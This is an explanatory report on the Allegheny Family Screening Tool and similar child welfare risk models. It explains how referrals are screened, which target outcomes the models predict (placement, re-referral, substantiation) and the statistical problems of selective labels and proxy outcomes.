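# What child welfare risk scores predict: the Allegheny Family Screening Tool and its target outcomes

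## How a report of abuse or neglect is handled and scored

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) is a statistical model that child welfare workers have used since August 2016 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone reports that a child may be abused or neglected, the tool uses county records about the people involved to produce a score from 1 to 20. A high score means that children with similar records often went into foster care within two years. Hotline staff consider the score and the caller's account when deciding whether to send an investigator.

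Agencies elsewhere in the United States use similar models. Every agency wants to know which children will come to harm, but no record measures harm directly, so developers train each model to predict some other event that the records do contain. These events occur at different stages of a case and depend on different people, such as a neighbour who calls, a caseworker, a judge or a hospital doctor. Understanding a score therefore requires knowing how a case moves through the system.

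### From the hotline call to the courtroom

A case begins with a *referral*, a report to a child welfare agency that a child may be abused or neglected. People who meet children through their work, such as teachers, made 70.9 percent of reports nationally in 2023, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023*, a federal compilation of state records. In Pennsylvania, a caller can use ChildLine, the state's 24-hour hotline, or the county's own line. A referral usually names the child thought to be the victim, the parents, the alleged perpetrator, other children in the home and perhaps other adults at the address. The hotline worker, or call screener, enters these names and looks them up in the county's databases.

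If someone calls about the same child again, the new call is recorded as a *re-referral*, whether or not any official agrees that anything is wrong.

The next decision is whether to *screen in* the referral, which means opening an investigation, or to *screen out*, which means closing it without one. In Allegheny County, the screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides. Staff can also do a field screen, in which they check on the child's safety before deciding. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), the county's collected reports on the tool, staff used to have to do a field screen before screening out any referral involving a child aged 6 or younger. When the county introduced the AFST, it lowered the age limit to 3 and added some other triggers, including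 a fourth referral within two years for a family that nobody had investigated.

An investigator determines whether maltreatment occurred. *Substantiation* is the formal finding that it did, under the state's legal definition and standard of proof. Many agencies send some families to alternative response instead, where a worker assesses the family and offers services but makes no finding. Even if a child on that track was maltreated, the case cannot be substantiated unless the agency moves the family back to investigation.

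The agency also decides whether to open a case and provide continuing services, which Allegheny County calls accepting a family for service. Families used to get most help only after a case was opened. Since 2023 the county has offered in-home support, transport and household goods during investigations. In fiscal year 2024-25, 1,759 families received such help and 1,383 of them, or 78 percent, never had a case opened, according to the department's *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025). The department credits the early help, which may be right, but the figure has no comparison group, and some of these families would presumably have avoided a case anyway. The change also matters for any model trained on case openings, because a family with the same needs could have an open case in the 2016 records but not in the 2025 records.

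*Placement* is the removal of a child from home into foster care or other out-of-home care. A judge makes this decision rather than the agency, and lawyers represent the parents, the child and the county. But the case reaches the judge only because the agency investigated it and brought it to court.

Hospital injuries and deaths are recorded separately from hotline reports. A hospital records an injured child whether or not anyone called the hotline, so researchers use these events to check the scores against data from outside the agency.

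### Two kinds of report in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania law divides referrals into two classes. *Child protective services* (CPS) reports allege abuse or severe neglect, and the county must investigate every one, starting within 24 hours. *General protective services* (GPS) reports, the only class for which the AFST supports decisions, raise concerns that fall short of the state's legal definition of child abuse. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *General Protective Services* lists examples, including homelessness, domestic violence, a caregiver's drug use or mental illness, poor supervision, and a family's inability to provide basic necessities.

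The county may screen out a GPS report, and the AFST informs that decision. Of the 15,768 referrals that reached Allegheny County's call screeners in 2017, 11,751 were GPS reports, according to the county department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Staff use the tool to help sort through these vaguer or milder allegations, some of which come from callers who know only part of what is going on in the home. They do not use it to decide whether to investigate allegations that meet the legal definition of abuse.

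In both classes, reports far outnumber confirmed findings. According to the Pennsylvania Department of Human Services, the state recorded 39,486 reports of suspected child abuse in 2025, and investigators substantiated 11.6 percent of them. Counties screened out about half of all GPS reports and found 22 percent of the ones they assessed "valid," which is roughly equivalent to substantiated, according to Pennsylvania Partnerships for Children's *2026 State of the Child* (2026).

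According to Allegheny County's figures, staff screened in 41.4 percent of GPS referrals between December 2016 and November 2018 and accepted 39.1 percent of those for service. About 9 percent of the investigations led to the removal of at least one child within 90 days. Out of 1,000 GPS referrals, then, roughly 414 led to an investigation, 162 to an open case and 37 to a removal in that time. The share of children affected is larger over a longer period. Among children named in referrals between 2010 and 2014, 49 percent had a re-referral within two years and 9 percent went into placement. When a model is trained to predict re-referral rather than placement, its target outcome is therefore more than five times as common.

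### National figures

The Children's Bureau released the 2024 edition of its *Child Maltreatment* series in January 2026. This section takes that report's main counts from Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog commentary on it. The foster care figures come from the Children's Bureau's *The AFCARS Dashboard*, which draws on a separate federal data system. Federal fiscal years end on 30 September.

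| Event | Number | What the number counts | Fiscal year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals received | 4,365,000 (estimate) | Referrals | 2024 |
| Investigation or alternative response | 2,058,720 | Referrals | 2024 |
| Confirmed victims | 532,228 | Children | 2024 |
| Entries to foster care | 172,600 | Children | 2024 |
| Entries to foster care | 175,008 (preliminary) | Children | 2025 |

Dividing one row by another can be misleading because a referral often concerns more than one child, with an average of about 1.8 in 2023. The rise in foster care entries between 2024 and 2025 may partly reflect the addition of Washington State's records in 2025. On 30 September 2025, 331,747 children were in foster care. Among children who entered that year, the recorded circumstances included neglect for 55 percent, a caretaker's drug use for 29 percent and physical abuse for 13 percent; a child can have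 several.

Agencies screened in 47.1 percent of referrals in 2024, down from 57.6 percent in 2017. Confirmed victims also fell, from 9.2 per 1,000 children in 2018 to 7.2 in 2024. Child Welfare Monitor argues that changes in state policy have influenced these numbers too heavily for them to show a decline in maltreatment. Finkelhor and Saito (2026), in *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024*, point out that reports to agencies have increased over time while confirmed cases have declined. That pattern fits a change in how agencies respond, though it does not rule out a real fall in abuse. Counts of agency decisions may therefore not reflect how many children are harmed.

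The federal figures also leave out most of the reports the AFST is used for, because Pennsylvania does not send its GPS reports to the national data system. In 2024 the state received 176,496 GPS reports and 41,070 CPS reports.

### What a predictive risk model does

A *predictive risk model* is a formula that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely an event is. Developers build one from old cases whose outcome they know. For the first AFST, they used nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014. For each referral, they gathered the information in the county's databases when the call came in, such as earlier referrals, jail bookings and contact with publicly funded mental health services. Each piece of information is a *predictor*. They then looked up what happened over the following two years, for example whether a judge had placed the child in foster care. The event the model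 is meant to predict is the *target outcome*.

A fitting procedure assigns each predictor a weight so that the weighted total tends to be high for children who had the target outcome and low for those who did not. When a new call arrives, the tool applies those weights to the child's records. The weights reflect associations in past cases, which may not be causal. If children whose fathers had been in jail went into care more often, a father's jail booking can raise a child's score even if he never posed a danger to the child.

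Better predictors make a model more accurate at predicting its target outcome, whereas changing the target outcome changes what the model predicts, even if every predictor stays the same.

Developers commonly report a model's performance as its *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen child who had the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen child who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

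Take seven children. Judges later placed three of them, who had scored 18, 14 and 9. The other four stayed at home and had scored 16, 10, 7 and 3. Pairing each placed child with each child who stayed home gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The child with 18 outscores all four of the others, the child with 14 outscores three, and the child with 9 outscores two. The model ranks 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 of the 12 pairs correctly, so its AUC is 9/12, or 0.75. (A tie would count as half.)

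Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, is more familiar than AUC but of little use for rare events. If 9 percent of children go into placement, a model that predicted "no placement" for every child would be right 91 percent of the time. Its AUC would be only 0.5, because it would give every child the same prediction.

The AUC measures only how well the scores rank children, so an AUC of 0.75 does not mean that 75 percent of high-scoring children went into care. It also compares the scores only with the target outcome. Suppose the child who scored 3 and stayed at home was badly hurt, and nobody reported it. The AUC would still be 0.75, because the calculation counts that child's low score as a success.

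### How widely agencies use such models

Child welfare agencies were already scoring families before 2016. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), about two thirds of states use some version of Structured Decision Making, a set of forms on which workers answer questions about a family and add up the result. Most other states have their own checklists. A predictive risk model instead takes its information from existing databases, so nobody has to fill in a form, and bases its weights on past outcomes.

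In 2021 the American Civil Liberties Union counted 11 states where agencies used predictive tools and 26 where agencies had considered them. The Allegheny department's 2024 brief lists Los Angeles County in California and Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas counties in Colorado among the places with systems similar to the AFST. A state in such a count may therefore have only one or two counties that use a model.

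Agencies have also begun to try algorithms at other points in the system. Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (December 2026) reported a three-year, $600,000 federal pilot to match foster children with families. Such a tool serves a different purpose from the AFST, since it is used only after a child has entered care.

### Who built the AFST, and its versions

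Allegheny County was well placed to try a predictive model because it already had a data warehouse that linked records from many public services. Screeners could look people up in it and had to review what they found, but they had no consistent way to weigh it. In 2014 the county's Department of Human Services asked for proposals and received 15. It chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, then at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, that included Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California. The project did not settle on using a model at the hotline until mid-2015. Two ethicists, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, reviewed the plan before launch. Development and two outside evaluations cost $1,185,424, including $500,000 to design the model, and local foundations helped to pay.

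Version 1 (V1) ran from August 2016 to November 2018. Its two models estimated the chance of placement within two years if staff screened the child in, and the chance of re-referral within two years if they screened the child out. Version 2 (V2) replaced it in December 2018 and predicted only placement, because the county had concluded that the re-referral scores tracked serious abuse and neglect less closely. The developers also removed public benefits data and most behavioural health records from the predictors, and added birth records and, at the screeners' request, details of the current allegation. The department reports AUCs for predicting placement of 0.70 for V1 and 0.76 for V2. An earlier figure for V1 was too high because of an error in splitting the data.

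Version 3 (V3) was in use by 2023, but its start date is less clear. A chart in the county's 2024 brief labels scores from July 2019 to December 2020 as V3 scores. Screeners may have seen these scores at the time, or analysts may have calculated them later.

The tool has always scored every child on the referral, not just the alleged victim, and used the highest score. Very high scores have always made investigation the default, which supervisors can override, and since V2 very low scores have made screening out the default. The department stated in 2019, and again in the 2024 brief, that investigators do not see the score. If they did, a high score might make a removal more likely, and the model would appear to have predicted an event that it had helped to cause. Withholding the score does not fully prevent this, because the score still influences which families investigators visit.

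In October 2026, the county's web page for the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* described the tool as in use but did not name a version. According to the page, the score estimates "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". The department's 2024 brief defined the estimate more exactly, as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.

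## Harm as the thing to be predicted, and why no record measures it

Harming a child and removing a child from home are different events, although the county uses both to explain the same score. A judge can remove a child who would have been safe at home, and a parent can badly hurt a child whose case never reaches a judge. The tool's developers knew about this difference from the start. They wanted to predict harm but had no measure of it, so they had to use events that the county did record.

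### Latent risk

In their April 2017 methodology report, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services later included in its collected reports, the developers write that a call screener has to judge whether abuse or neglect has occurred and how likely the child is to come to harm if the agency does nothing. They call the underlying chance of that future harm *latent risk*. When it is high enough, the county may be justified in stepping in, even against the family's wishes. The developers concede that "high enough" is a value judgement and varies with the setting.

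Latent risk differs from the contents of the county's databases in two ways. The databases hold calls, findings and court orders, and a child can suffer harm that leads to none of these. They also describe what happened after the agency responded, whereas latent risk concerns what would have happened without a response. Suppose a caseworker finds a toddler alone with a father who is too drunk to stand, and arranges for the grandmother to move in. Nothing further happens for two years. The toddler's latent risk was high, but a model trained on the records would treat the case as an example of a safe child.

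Ideal data would come from children named in a referral whom nobody then investigated, helped or removed. Researchers would follow them for two years and count how many suffered abuse or neglect. Hospitals can come close to this, because developers modeling the risk that a discharged patient will return typically use patients who received no services after discharge. A child welfare agency could produce equivalent data only by leaving reported children alone, and the 2017 report states that such a dataset is never available in child protection. Allegheny County had opened an investigation for about half of the children in its historical data. Any predictors found in these historical data reflect both underlying risk and the habits of the staff who screened the calls.

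The developers also had to decide how far ahead to predict. Child welfare workers disagree about whether a hotline assessment should address the present crisis or the child's longer-term prospects. The team chose what it called "long arc" risk, over two years, reasoning that screeners already focus on the current allegation and could use a reminder of the family's wider history. A child with a new injury and few records can therefore have a low score and still need a visit that day.

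### The outcomes the developers considered

To choose a target outcome, the developers asked how a good screening decision would show up in the records. They reasoned that if staff screen out a child who has little need of help, people should have little reason to call about that child again. One candidate was therefore *re-referral*, which was common, with 53 percent of screened-out children referred again within two years.

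The developers also considered *substantiation* as the outcome to predict, since few screened-out children should later turn out to be confirmed victims. They had to drop it because substantiation does not have a very meaningful definition for GPS referrals, the only ones that staff can choose to screen out.

*Deaths and near-deaths* are the most objective outcomes on the list. Pennsylvania reviews them under Act 33 when maltreatment caused them. The developers looked for children who had a referral between April 2010 and February 2015 and an Act 33 event more than 50 days later, a gap meant to ensure that the call and the event concerned separate incidents. They found 21 cases, too few to build a model on. Staff had screened out the referral in 10 of them. The team could calculate a placement score for 18 of the cases, and half of those scored 15 or more.

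That left *placement*, which is among the most extreme steps an agency can take and signals that workers feared for the child's safety at home. Its meaning depends on whether hotline staff screened the call in. A placement after a screen-out suggests that staff missed something. For calls that were screened in, the developers saw two opposite readings. If investigations prevent harm, a good agency should have fewer placements among the children it investigates. If many placements are inevitable, it should have more among those children, because it has picked the right ones to investigate. The developers leaned towards the second reading but had no data that could distinguish it from the first.

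They also weighed the consequences of mistakes in each direction. An investigation intrudes on a family and can stigmatise it, so they argued that society should want as few as possible, other things being equal. But an investigation can also lead a family to better services. According to a footnote in the report, even the absence of later contact with the agency is good news only if somebody dealt with the original danger.

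This reasoning led to V1's two targets, re-referral after a screen-out and placement after a screen-in. The developers tied each target to a specific screening decision because past decisions had shaped every outcome in the data.

Each target resembles latent risk in only one respect. Re-referral after a screen-out concerns the right situation, in which the agency does not act on the call, but the event is only another report. Placement after a screen-in is much more serious, but it happens to children the agency has investigated, so a model that predicts it estimates how often investigated children end up in care. A screener considering closing a case needs to know what would happen to the child without an investigation.

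### Two outcomes for every child, only one of them observed

Statisticians describe this situation with *potential outcomes*. Let T be the screening decision, with T = 1 for screen-in and T = 0 for screen-out. Each child then has two potential outcomes: Y₁, what would happen after a screen-in, and Y₀, what would happen after a screen-out. Each equals 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The recorded outcome Y is whichever of the two matches the decision that staff took:

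Y = T × Y₁ + (1 − T) × Y₀

If staff screen a child out and no new call comes, then Y₀ = 0 for that child, and Y₁ will never be known. Latent risk is the probability that Y₀ = 1 when the event is harm. (Strictly, Y₀ describes a child whom staff screened out at this call. A neighbour may ring again a month later and prompt an investigation, so two years after a screen-out are not always two years of inaction.)

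The recorded outcomes from which a model learns are called labels. Researchers call them *selective labels* when a past decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can find out whether that person would have committed a crime while free. A model trained on released defendants therefore learns only from people whom judges considered safe enough to release.

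De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, analyzed 83,311 Allegheny referrals concerning 47,305 children and treated placement as observed only for screened-in children. A model trained on those children estimates how likely placement is for a child with given records whom a screener also thought worth investigating, not for every child with those records. But hotline staff need a score for every child, including many whom they would never have investigated. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the county's own model as estimating the probability that an investigation will end in placement. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, in its 2024 brief, leaves the investigation out when defining what the model estimates.

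The county records some placements of children whom staff had screened out, usually because a later call brought the family back to its attention. If such a child has no recorded placement, the child may have been safe, or nobody may have checked.

### A worked example with 1,000 children

The 2017 report gives enough figures to show how much selective labels hide. Staff screened in 48 percent of GPS referrals. Within two years, 13 percent of screened-in children went into placement, compared with 5 percent of screened-out children. Apply these rates to 1,000 children:

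- Staff screen in 480, and 62 of them go into placement.
- Staff screen out 520, and 26 of them go into placement.

The total is 88, which agrees with the county's overall rate of 9 percent. (The 48 percent counts referrals from April 2010 to May 2016, whereas the placement rates count children in referrals from March 2010 to April 2014. The agreement suggests that mixing them does little damage.)

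Screened-in children were more than twice as likely to enter care. It would be natural to conclude that staff had picked out the children at higher risk, and they may well have done so. To measure how well, one would need to know how many of the 480 would have entered care if staff had screened them out. Call that unknown rate r. The gap of 8 percentage points then splits into two parts:

13 − 5 = (13 − r) + (r − 5)

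The first bracket is the effect of investigating these children, and the second is the difference in risk between the two groups, as measured by placement. The records contain the 13 and the 5 but no information about r. Three invented values of r show the range of possibilities.

| If staff had screened out all 480 | Placements among the 480 | Effect of investigating them | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
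| r = 5 percent | 24 | 38 more placements | Investigation alone; the groups were equally risky |
| r = 13 percent | 62 | None overall | Difference in risk alone |
| r = 20 percent | 96 | 34 fewer placements | A large difference in risk, partly offset by help |

All three rows fit the county's figures exactly. An investigation can prevent a removal or lead to one. The investigator may arrange help that makes a removal unnecessary, but also enters the home, sees things that nobody would otherwise have reported, and can take the case to court. In the middle row, investigations might not have affected any removals, or they might have averted 20 and led to 20 others.

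Measured by re-referral, however, the screened-out children look like the riskier group. Within two years, 53 percent of them were referred again, compared with 45 percent of screened-in children. Investigations may have helped, or people may have seen less reason to call about a family that already had a caseworker. The same arithmetic applies to re-referral, with a different unknown r.

### Estimating what would have happened

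Statisticians have methods for estimating the missing outcome, and Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, tried them on Allegheny data. They compared two kinds of model. An *observational* model learns from all past cases, whichever decision staff took, and estimates the chance of the event under the old mixture of decisions. A *counterfactual* model estimates the chance of the event if staff screen the child out. It learns only from the children whom staff did screen out. If X stands for everything the records contain about a child, the justification takes two steps:

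P(Y₀ = 1 given X) = P(Y₀ = 1 given X and T = 0) = P(Y = 1 given X and T = 0)

The left side is the quantity the screener needs, and the right side uses only recorded facts. Equating the two requires three assumptions.

The first step assumes *exchangeability*, which means that among children with identical records, the staff's decision is unrelated to what would happen if the child were screened out. This fails if a screener hears panic in a caller's voice, sends an investigator for that reason, and never records it. The screened-out children would then be safer than screened-in children with the same records, and a model trained on the screened-out children would underestimate the danger to the screened-in ones. No one can test this assumption with the available data. Coston and colleagues consider it plausible here because their data included the type of allegation and the workers' own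 ratings of risk and danger.

*Consistency* allows the second step. It means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the decision taken, and that a decision about one family does not change the outcome for another. Coston and colleagues think one investigation is unlikely to affect another case, though a shortage of investigators could weaken that argument.

*Positivity* means that every kind of child must have had some chance of a screen-out, since otherwise the records contain no screened-out children of that kind to learn from. Coston and colleagues suggest setting aside cases in which the decision is nearly certain, where staff do not need a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that the assumption often holds under selective labels. In their Allegheny data, a model could predict many screen-ins with high confidence but few screen-outs. The records are therefore least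 informative about Y₀ for the children whom staff almost always investigate, presumably those they worry about most.

Testing a counterfactual model raises the same difficulty as building it, because the right answer is missing for every screened-in child. Coston and colleagues used a *doubly robust* estimate. It starts with a model's prediction for each child and corrects it using the screened-out children, giving more weight to those of a kind that staff rarely screened out. If s is the predicted chance of re-referral after a screen-out, and q is the chance that staff screen out a child of this kind, each child contributes

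s + (1 − T) × (Y − s) / q

Suppose a model predicts a 40 percent chance of re-referral for each of 100 similar children, when the true chance is 60 percent. Staff screen out a quarter of them. The 75 screened-in children contribute 0.4 each, or 30 in total. Of the 25 screened-out children, 15 have a re-referral and contribute 0.4 + 0.6/0.25 = 2.8 each, or 42. The other 10 contribute 0.4 − 0.4/0.25 = −1.2 each, or −12. The sum is 60 out of 100, which is the true rate, even though the model's prediction was wrong. The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is sound if either the predictions or the screening probabilities are right. It still depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the 75 would have fared like the 25 if screened out.

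Coston and colleagues first checked the method on 100,000 artificial cases, for which they knew both potential outcomes. Without intervention, 40 percent of the cases would have had the bad outcome. Only 17 percent had it in the recorded data, because intervention was common and worked well. The observational model appeared to be better when the researchers tested the models against the recorded outcomes, as is standard practice, but the counterfactual model was better when they used the true outcomes without intervention.

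### Results on Allegheny data

The real data covered more than 30,000 calls, with over 1,000 pieces of information on each. The researchers trained both models to predict re-referral within six months. They did not use placement because they thought it could be observed only after an investigation, and so could not be used to learn what happens without one.

The observational model again did better on the standard test, but the counterfactual model did better on the doubly robust test, which also indicated that the observational model underestimated risk. This pattern would appear if investigations and services had reduced re-referrals. With real children, however, the true answer is unknown, so Coston and colleagues added two checks based on what happened later in the screened-in cases.

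One check rests on the assumption that social workers are competent judges of risk. Children who went into placement should then tend to have the highest scores, followed by those whose families received services, with screened-out children lowest. The counterfactual model's scores followed that order. The observational model rated more of the screened-out children as high risk than of any other group. If staff had used it to screen in the top half of cases, roughly the actual screen-in rate, they would have screened out nearly 50 percent of the children who went into placement. With the counterfactual model, they would have screened in 73 percent of those children.

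The other check used the re-referral scores to predict placement among investigated children. The counterfactual model had an AUC of 0.62, while the observational model had an AUC of 0.48 (95 percent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.49), slightly worse than guessing. The likely reason is that families who received effective help had fewer re-referrals, so the observational model learned to associate their characteristics with low risk.

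These results are good evidence that ignoring past decisions can ruin a ranking. They are weaker evidence that the counterfactual model identifies children in danger, because both checks compare it with the later decisions of caseworkers and judges. An AUC of 0.62 is also modest, since V1's model trained directly on placement reached 0.70. V1 predicted re-referral on the condition that staff screened the child out, which is in principle the same remedy the counterfactual model uses, so it was not an example of the observational approach that did so badly.

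### When the assumptions are in doubt

Recent work on selective labels pays close attention to exchangeability. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers, such as judges, who know things that the records omit. In that case, the data can narrow the measures of error it studies to a range but not to a single value. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of predicting neurological recovery, finds the usual assumptions hard to justify when the prognosis a model is meant to support also determines whose recovery anyone observes. Call screening has much the same structure, since the screening decision that the score supports also determines which outcome the county sees.

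One alternative is to accept a range of estimates. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, estimates what would happen if an algorithm made every screening decision. Where staff and algorithm agreed, the researchers used the observed outcomes. For children whom staff had screened in but the algorithm would have screened out, they assumed that no child would have been worse off without the investigation, which is the most favourable assumption for the algorithm. For children whom only the algorithm would have screened in, they tried a range of values for how much an investigation reduces harm, so that readers can see how far the conclusion depends on each guess.

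De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using staff decisions to fill in missing outcomes. When experienced workers nearly always screen out a certain kind of case, the researchers assume the workers are right and record the missing outcome as "no placement". This made no difference to overall performance on the Allegheny referrals because so few screen-outs were that predictable. The method would also reproduce any mistake the workers share, a risk the researchers left for later study.

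### The recorded event is still a stand-in

Suppose that every assumption holds and a model gives the exact chance that someone will call again if staff screen a child out. It would still be the chance of a call. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, separate the two difficulties. They distinguish the outcome people care about, written Y*, from the recorded *proxy* Y, and list five ways in which a model of Y can mislead about Y*:

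- *Measurement error*: the proxy differs systematically from the outcome of interest.
- *Intervention effects*: past decisions changed the outcome.
- *Selective labels*: only the outcome under the chosen decision is visible.
- *Selection bias*: past decisions favoured some groups, which the data therefore over- or under-represent.
- *Confounding*: something unrecorded influenced both the decision and the outcome.

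They also divide building a tool into a *measurement* step, in which developers choose a recorded event to represent the outcome of interest, and a *prediction* step, in which they fit a model to that event. An AUC tests only the prediction step. Held-out data cannot test the measurement step, because none of it contains Y*. Of 72 experiments on people who work with algorithms that Guerdan and colleagues reviewed, 66 treated the proxy as the real outcome, assumed that the person and the model had the same information, and ignored any effect of the decision on the outcome.

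In a companion paper, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, show how the two difficulties interact. Each child now has four potential outcomes: harm after a screen-out, harm after a screen-in, and the proxy in each case. Let h be the chance of harm after a screen-out, a the chance that an unharmed child has the proxy event anyway, and b the chance that a harmed child does not. Then

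chance of proxy event = (1 − b) × h + a × (1 − h)

Re-referral, as a proxy for harm, can rise only slightly when harm doubles. Suppose people call again about 60 percent of harmed children and 30 percent of unharmed ones. (These rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.) If 10 percent of a group come to harm, the re-referral rate is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 33 percent. If 20 percent come to harm, it is 36 percent.

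The error rates can also change with the decision. Guerdan and colleagues found an example in medicine, where an algorithm used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Among patients without that need, high cost wrongly indicated it for 37 percent of those outside a special care programme and 64 percent of those enrolled. The difference is consistent with closer supervision generating more bills. A caseworker who visits a family might likewise notice and report things that would go unseen in a home without visits.

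Correcting for only past decisions or only errors in the proxy usually gives poor results. Guerdan and colleagues simulated five patterns of proxy error and measured how accurately models predicted the true outcome without intervention. A model with neither correction was right 47 to 56 percent of the time. Correcting only for past decisions gave 51 to 75 percent, with good results only when the proxy's two kinds of error were equally common. A model that had error-free outcomes but no correction for past decisions was right about 61 percent of the time. Correcting for both gave 73 to 75 percent when the true error rates were known, close to the 77 percent of an ideal model, but only 65 to 69 percent when the error rates had to be estimated.

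Researchers need outside knowledge to estimate the error rates, such as a group of people known to be free of the problem or a reliable figure for how common it is. Medical researchers can sometimes get this from biopsies or population studies. A child welfare agency would need to know how many of the children it screened out came to harm, but its records don't contain that number.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, also distinguish the effect of past decisions, which training on screened-out cases addresses under suitable conditions, from a poor proxy, which has no comparable fix. They tested whether language models, which analysts increasingly use to write statistical code, apply this remedy unprompted. Given artificial hotline records based on Allegheny's, six older models applied it in none of 169 responses, and five newer ones in 34 of 150. Another 86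 of the newer models' responses mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not correct it in the code. When the request described in plain language how screening affects outcomes, nearly all of the newer models' responses handled it correctly.

### Four tests for a target outcome

Since developers cannot avoid a proxy, they need grounds for preferring one to another. The 2017 reasoning and the later research suggest four tests.

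The predicted event should be closely tied to harm, meaning that it is common among children who come to harm and rare among the rest. Re-referral is doubtful by this standard. Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis (2023) point out in *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand* that V1's re-referral model gave high scores to children in custody disputes who were the subject of repeated calls. Guerdan and colleagues recommend training a model on one proxy and checking whether its scores also predict others. This check is more informative when the other proxy comes from outside the agency, since two agency records may agree only because they reflect the same caseworkers' opinions. They also recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which involves imagining that a model predicts the proxy perfectly and considering what would still be worrying. A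 model that predicted placement perfectly would identify every child whom a judge was going to remove, but it would give no warning about a child whose injuries nobody was going to report.

A model needs many examples of the event it predicts. The AFST's developers tried more than 800 variables and kept 112 in the two V1 models. Placement occurred in 9 percent of nearly 77,000 records, which gave them roughly 6,900 examples, compared with 21 deaths and near-deaths.

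The same facts should produce the same entry, no matter who handles the case or in what year. The developers found that Allegheny staff chose somewhat arbitrarily which children to record as the "victim" of a GPS referral, which is one reason the tool scores every child on the call. The law also requires the county to erase CPS referrals after a period that depends partly on the findings, so its older records of the most serious allegations were less complete than its recent ones.

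The decision that a risk score informs should not cause the outcome being predicted or determine whether anyone records it. Otherwise the score may reflect how the agency behaves but be presented to its staff as a forecast about the child. Out-of-home placement is the outcome most affected by this problem, because the agency itself brings the case to court. Injuries treated in hospital are much less affected, although an investigation can still prevent them.

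A target outcome should reflect harm and occur often enough to train a model on, but these requirements conflict. Deaths are unmistakably harm, but they are too rare. Re-referrals are common because a caller needs no proof, which also makes them weaker evidence of what happened to the child. An investigator's finding should be closer to the facts than a call, but it depends on whether the agency investigated and on what the law counts as maltreatment.

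## Substantiation: a formal finding that maltreatment occurred

A caller can make a referral because they are worried about a child, but an investigator has to look into what happened and conclude that it was maltreatment to substantiate it. Substantiation is therefore an obvious candidate for developers who need a recorded event to represent harm. However, the finding records what an investigator could establish, which depends on the place, the year and the evidence as well as on what happened to the child.

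### How the same facts can lead to different findings

States define abuse and neglect differently, so conduct that counts as neglect in one state may not in another. The possible findings also differ. *Differentiating Between Substantiated, Suspected, and Unsubstantiated Maltreatment in Canada* (Trocmé, Knoke and colleagues, 2009) describes systems with two categories, substantiated and unsubstantiated, and systems with a third, "suspected". If an investigator believes that a father hit his son but cannot show it, the case can be recorded as suspected in a three-category system. In a two-category system, it would be recorded as unsubstantiated, the same finding as for a child who was not hit.

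The standard of proof sets how sure an investigator must be to make a finding. New York required only "some credible evidence" of maltreatment until January 2022, when it began requiring a preponderance of the evidence, which means that maltreatment is more likely than not. An investigator who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a mother caused a bruise might have been able to make a finding under the old standard, but cannot under the new one.

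New York City agencies received 60,571 reports in fiscal year 2024, and investigators substantiated 22.6 percent of them, according to the Center for New York City Affairs' *Watching the Numbers 2025* (2025). That was the lowest share in 25 years of tracking, down from roughly 35 to 40 percent in the decade before the pandemic. The share was already falling during the pandemic, so the new standard probably explains only part of the drop.

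Families on an alternative response track get no finding. New York City's version, Collaborative Assessment, Response, Engagement & Support (CARES), handles a growing share of the city's child protection cases. In a dataset of findings, a child in a CARES case looks the same as a child whom an investigator judged safe, unless the developers treat the two separately.

### Why Allegheny County could not use it

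The AFST's developers had to drop substantiation because it means little for GPS referrals. A CPS referral leads to a determination of whether abuse occurred, and the perpetrator's name may go on a state register, according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation* (2019). A GPS referral may describe only a risk of harm, with no single past act for an investigator to confirm. A county may mark a GPS report "valid" simply because a teenager has been missing school.

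A model trained on CPS findings alone would have used only a small share of the county's reports. CPS referrals made up 17 percent of reports in 2015, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Screeners also have no decision to make about CPS referrals, so the model would have been trained on different reports from the ones it scored to inform their decisions.

### Arguments for and against training on findings

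The main argument for using substantiation as the target outcome is that someone has investigated the allegation and reached a conclusion. A parent in a custody dispute can make ten calls and create ten referrals without producing a finding. Findings also record the type of maltreatment, so developers can predict only confirmed physical abuse, for example. Unlike deaths, findings are common enough to train a model on.

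Some evidence suggests that findings reflect real differences in danger. In *Preventable Injury Deaths*, Putnam-Hornstein (2012) compared substantiated allegations in California with deaths from preventable injuries. Relative to excess deaths, black children had no more substantiated allegations than white children. She took this as evidence against systematic racial bias in how the state's investigators reach findings.

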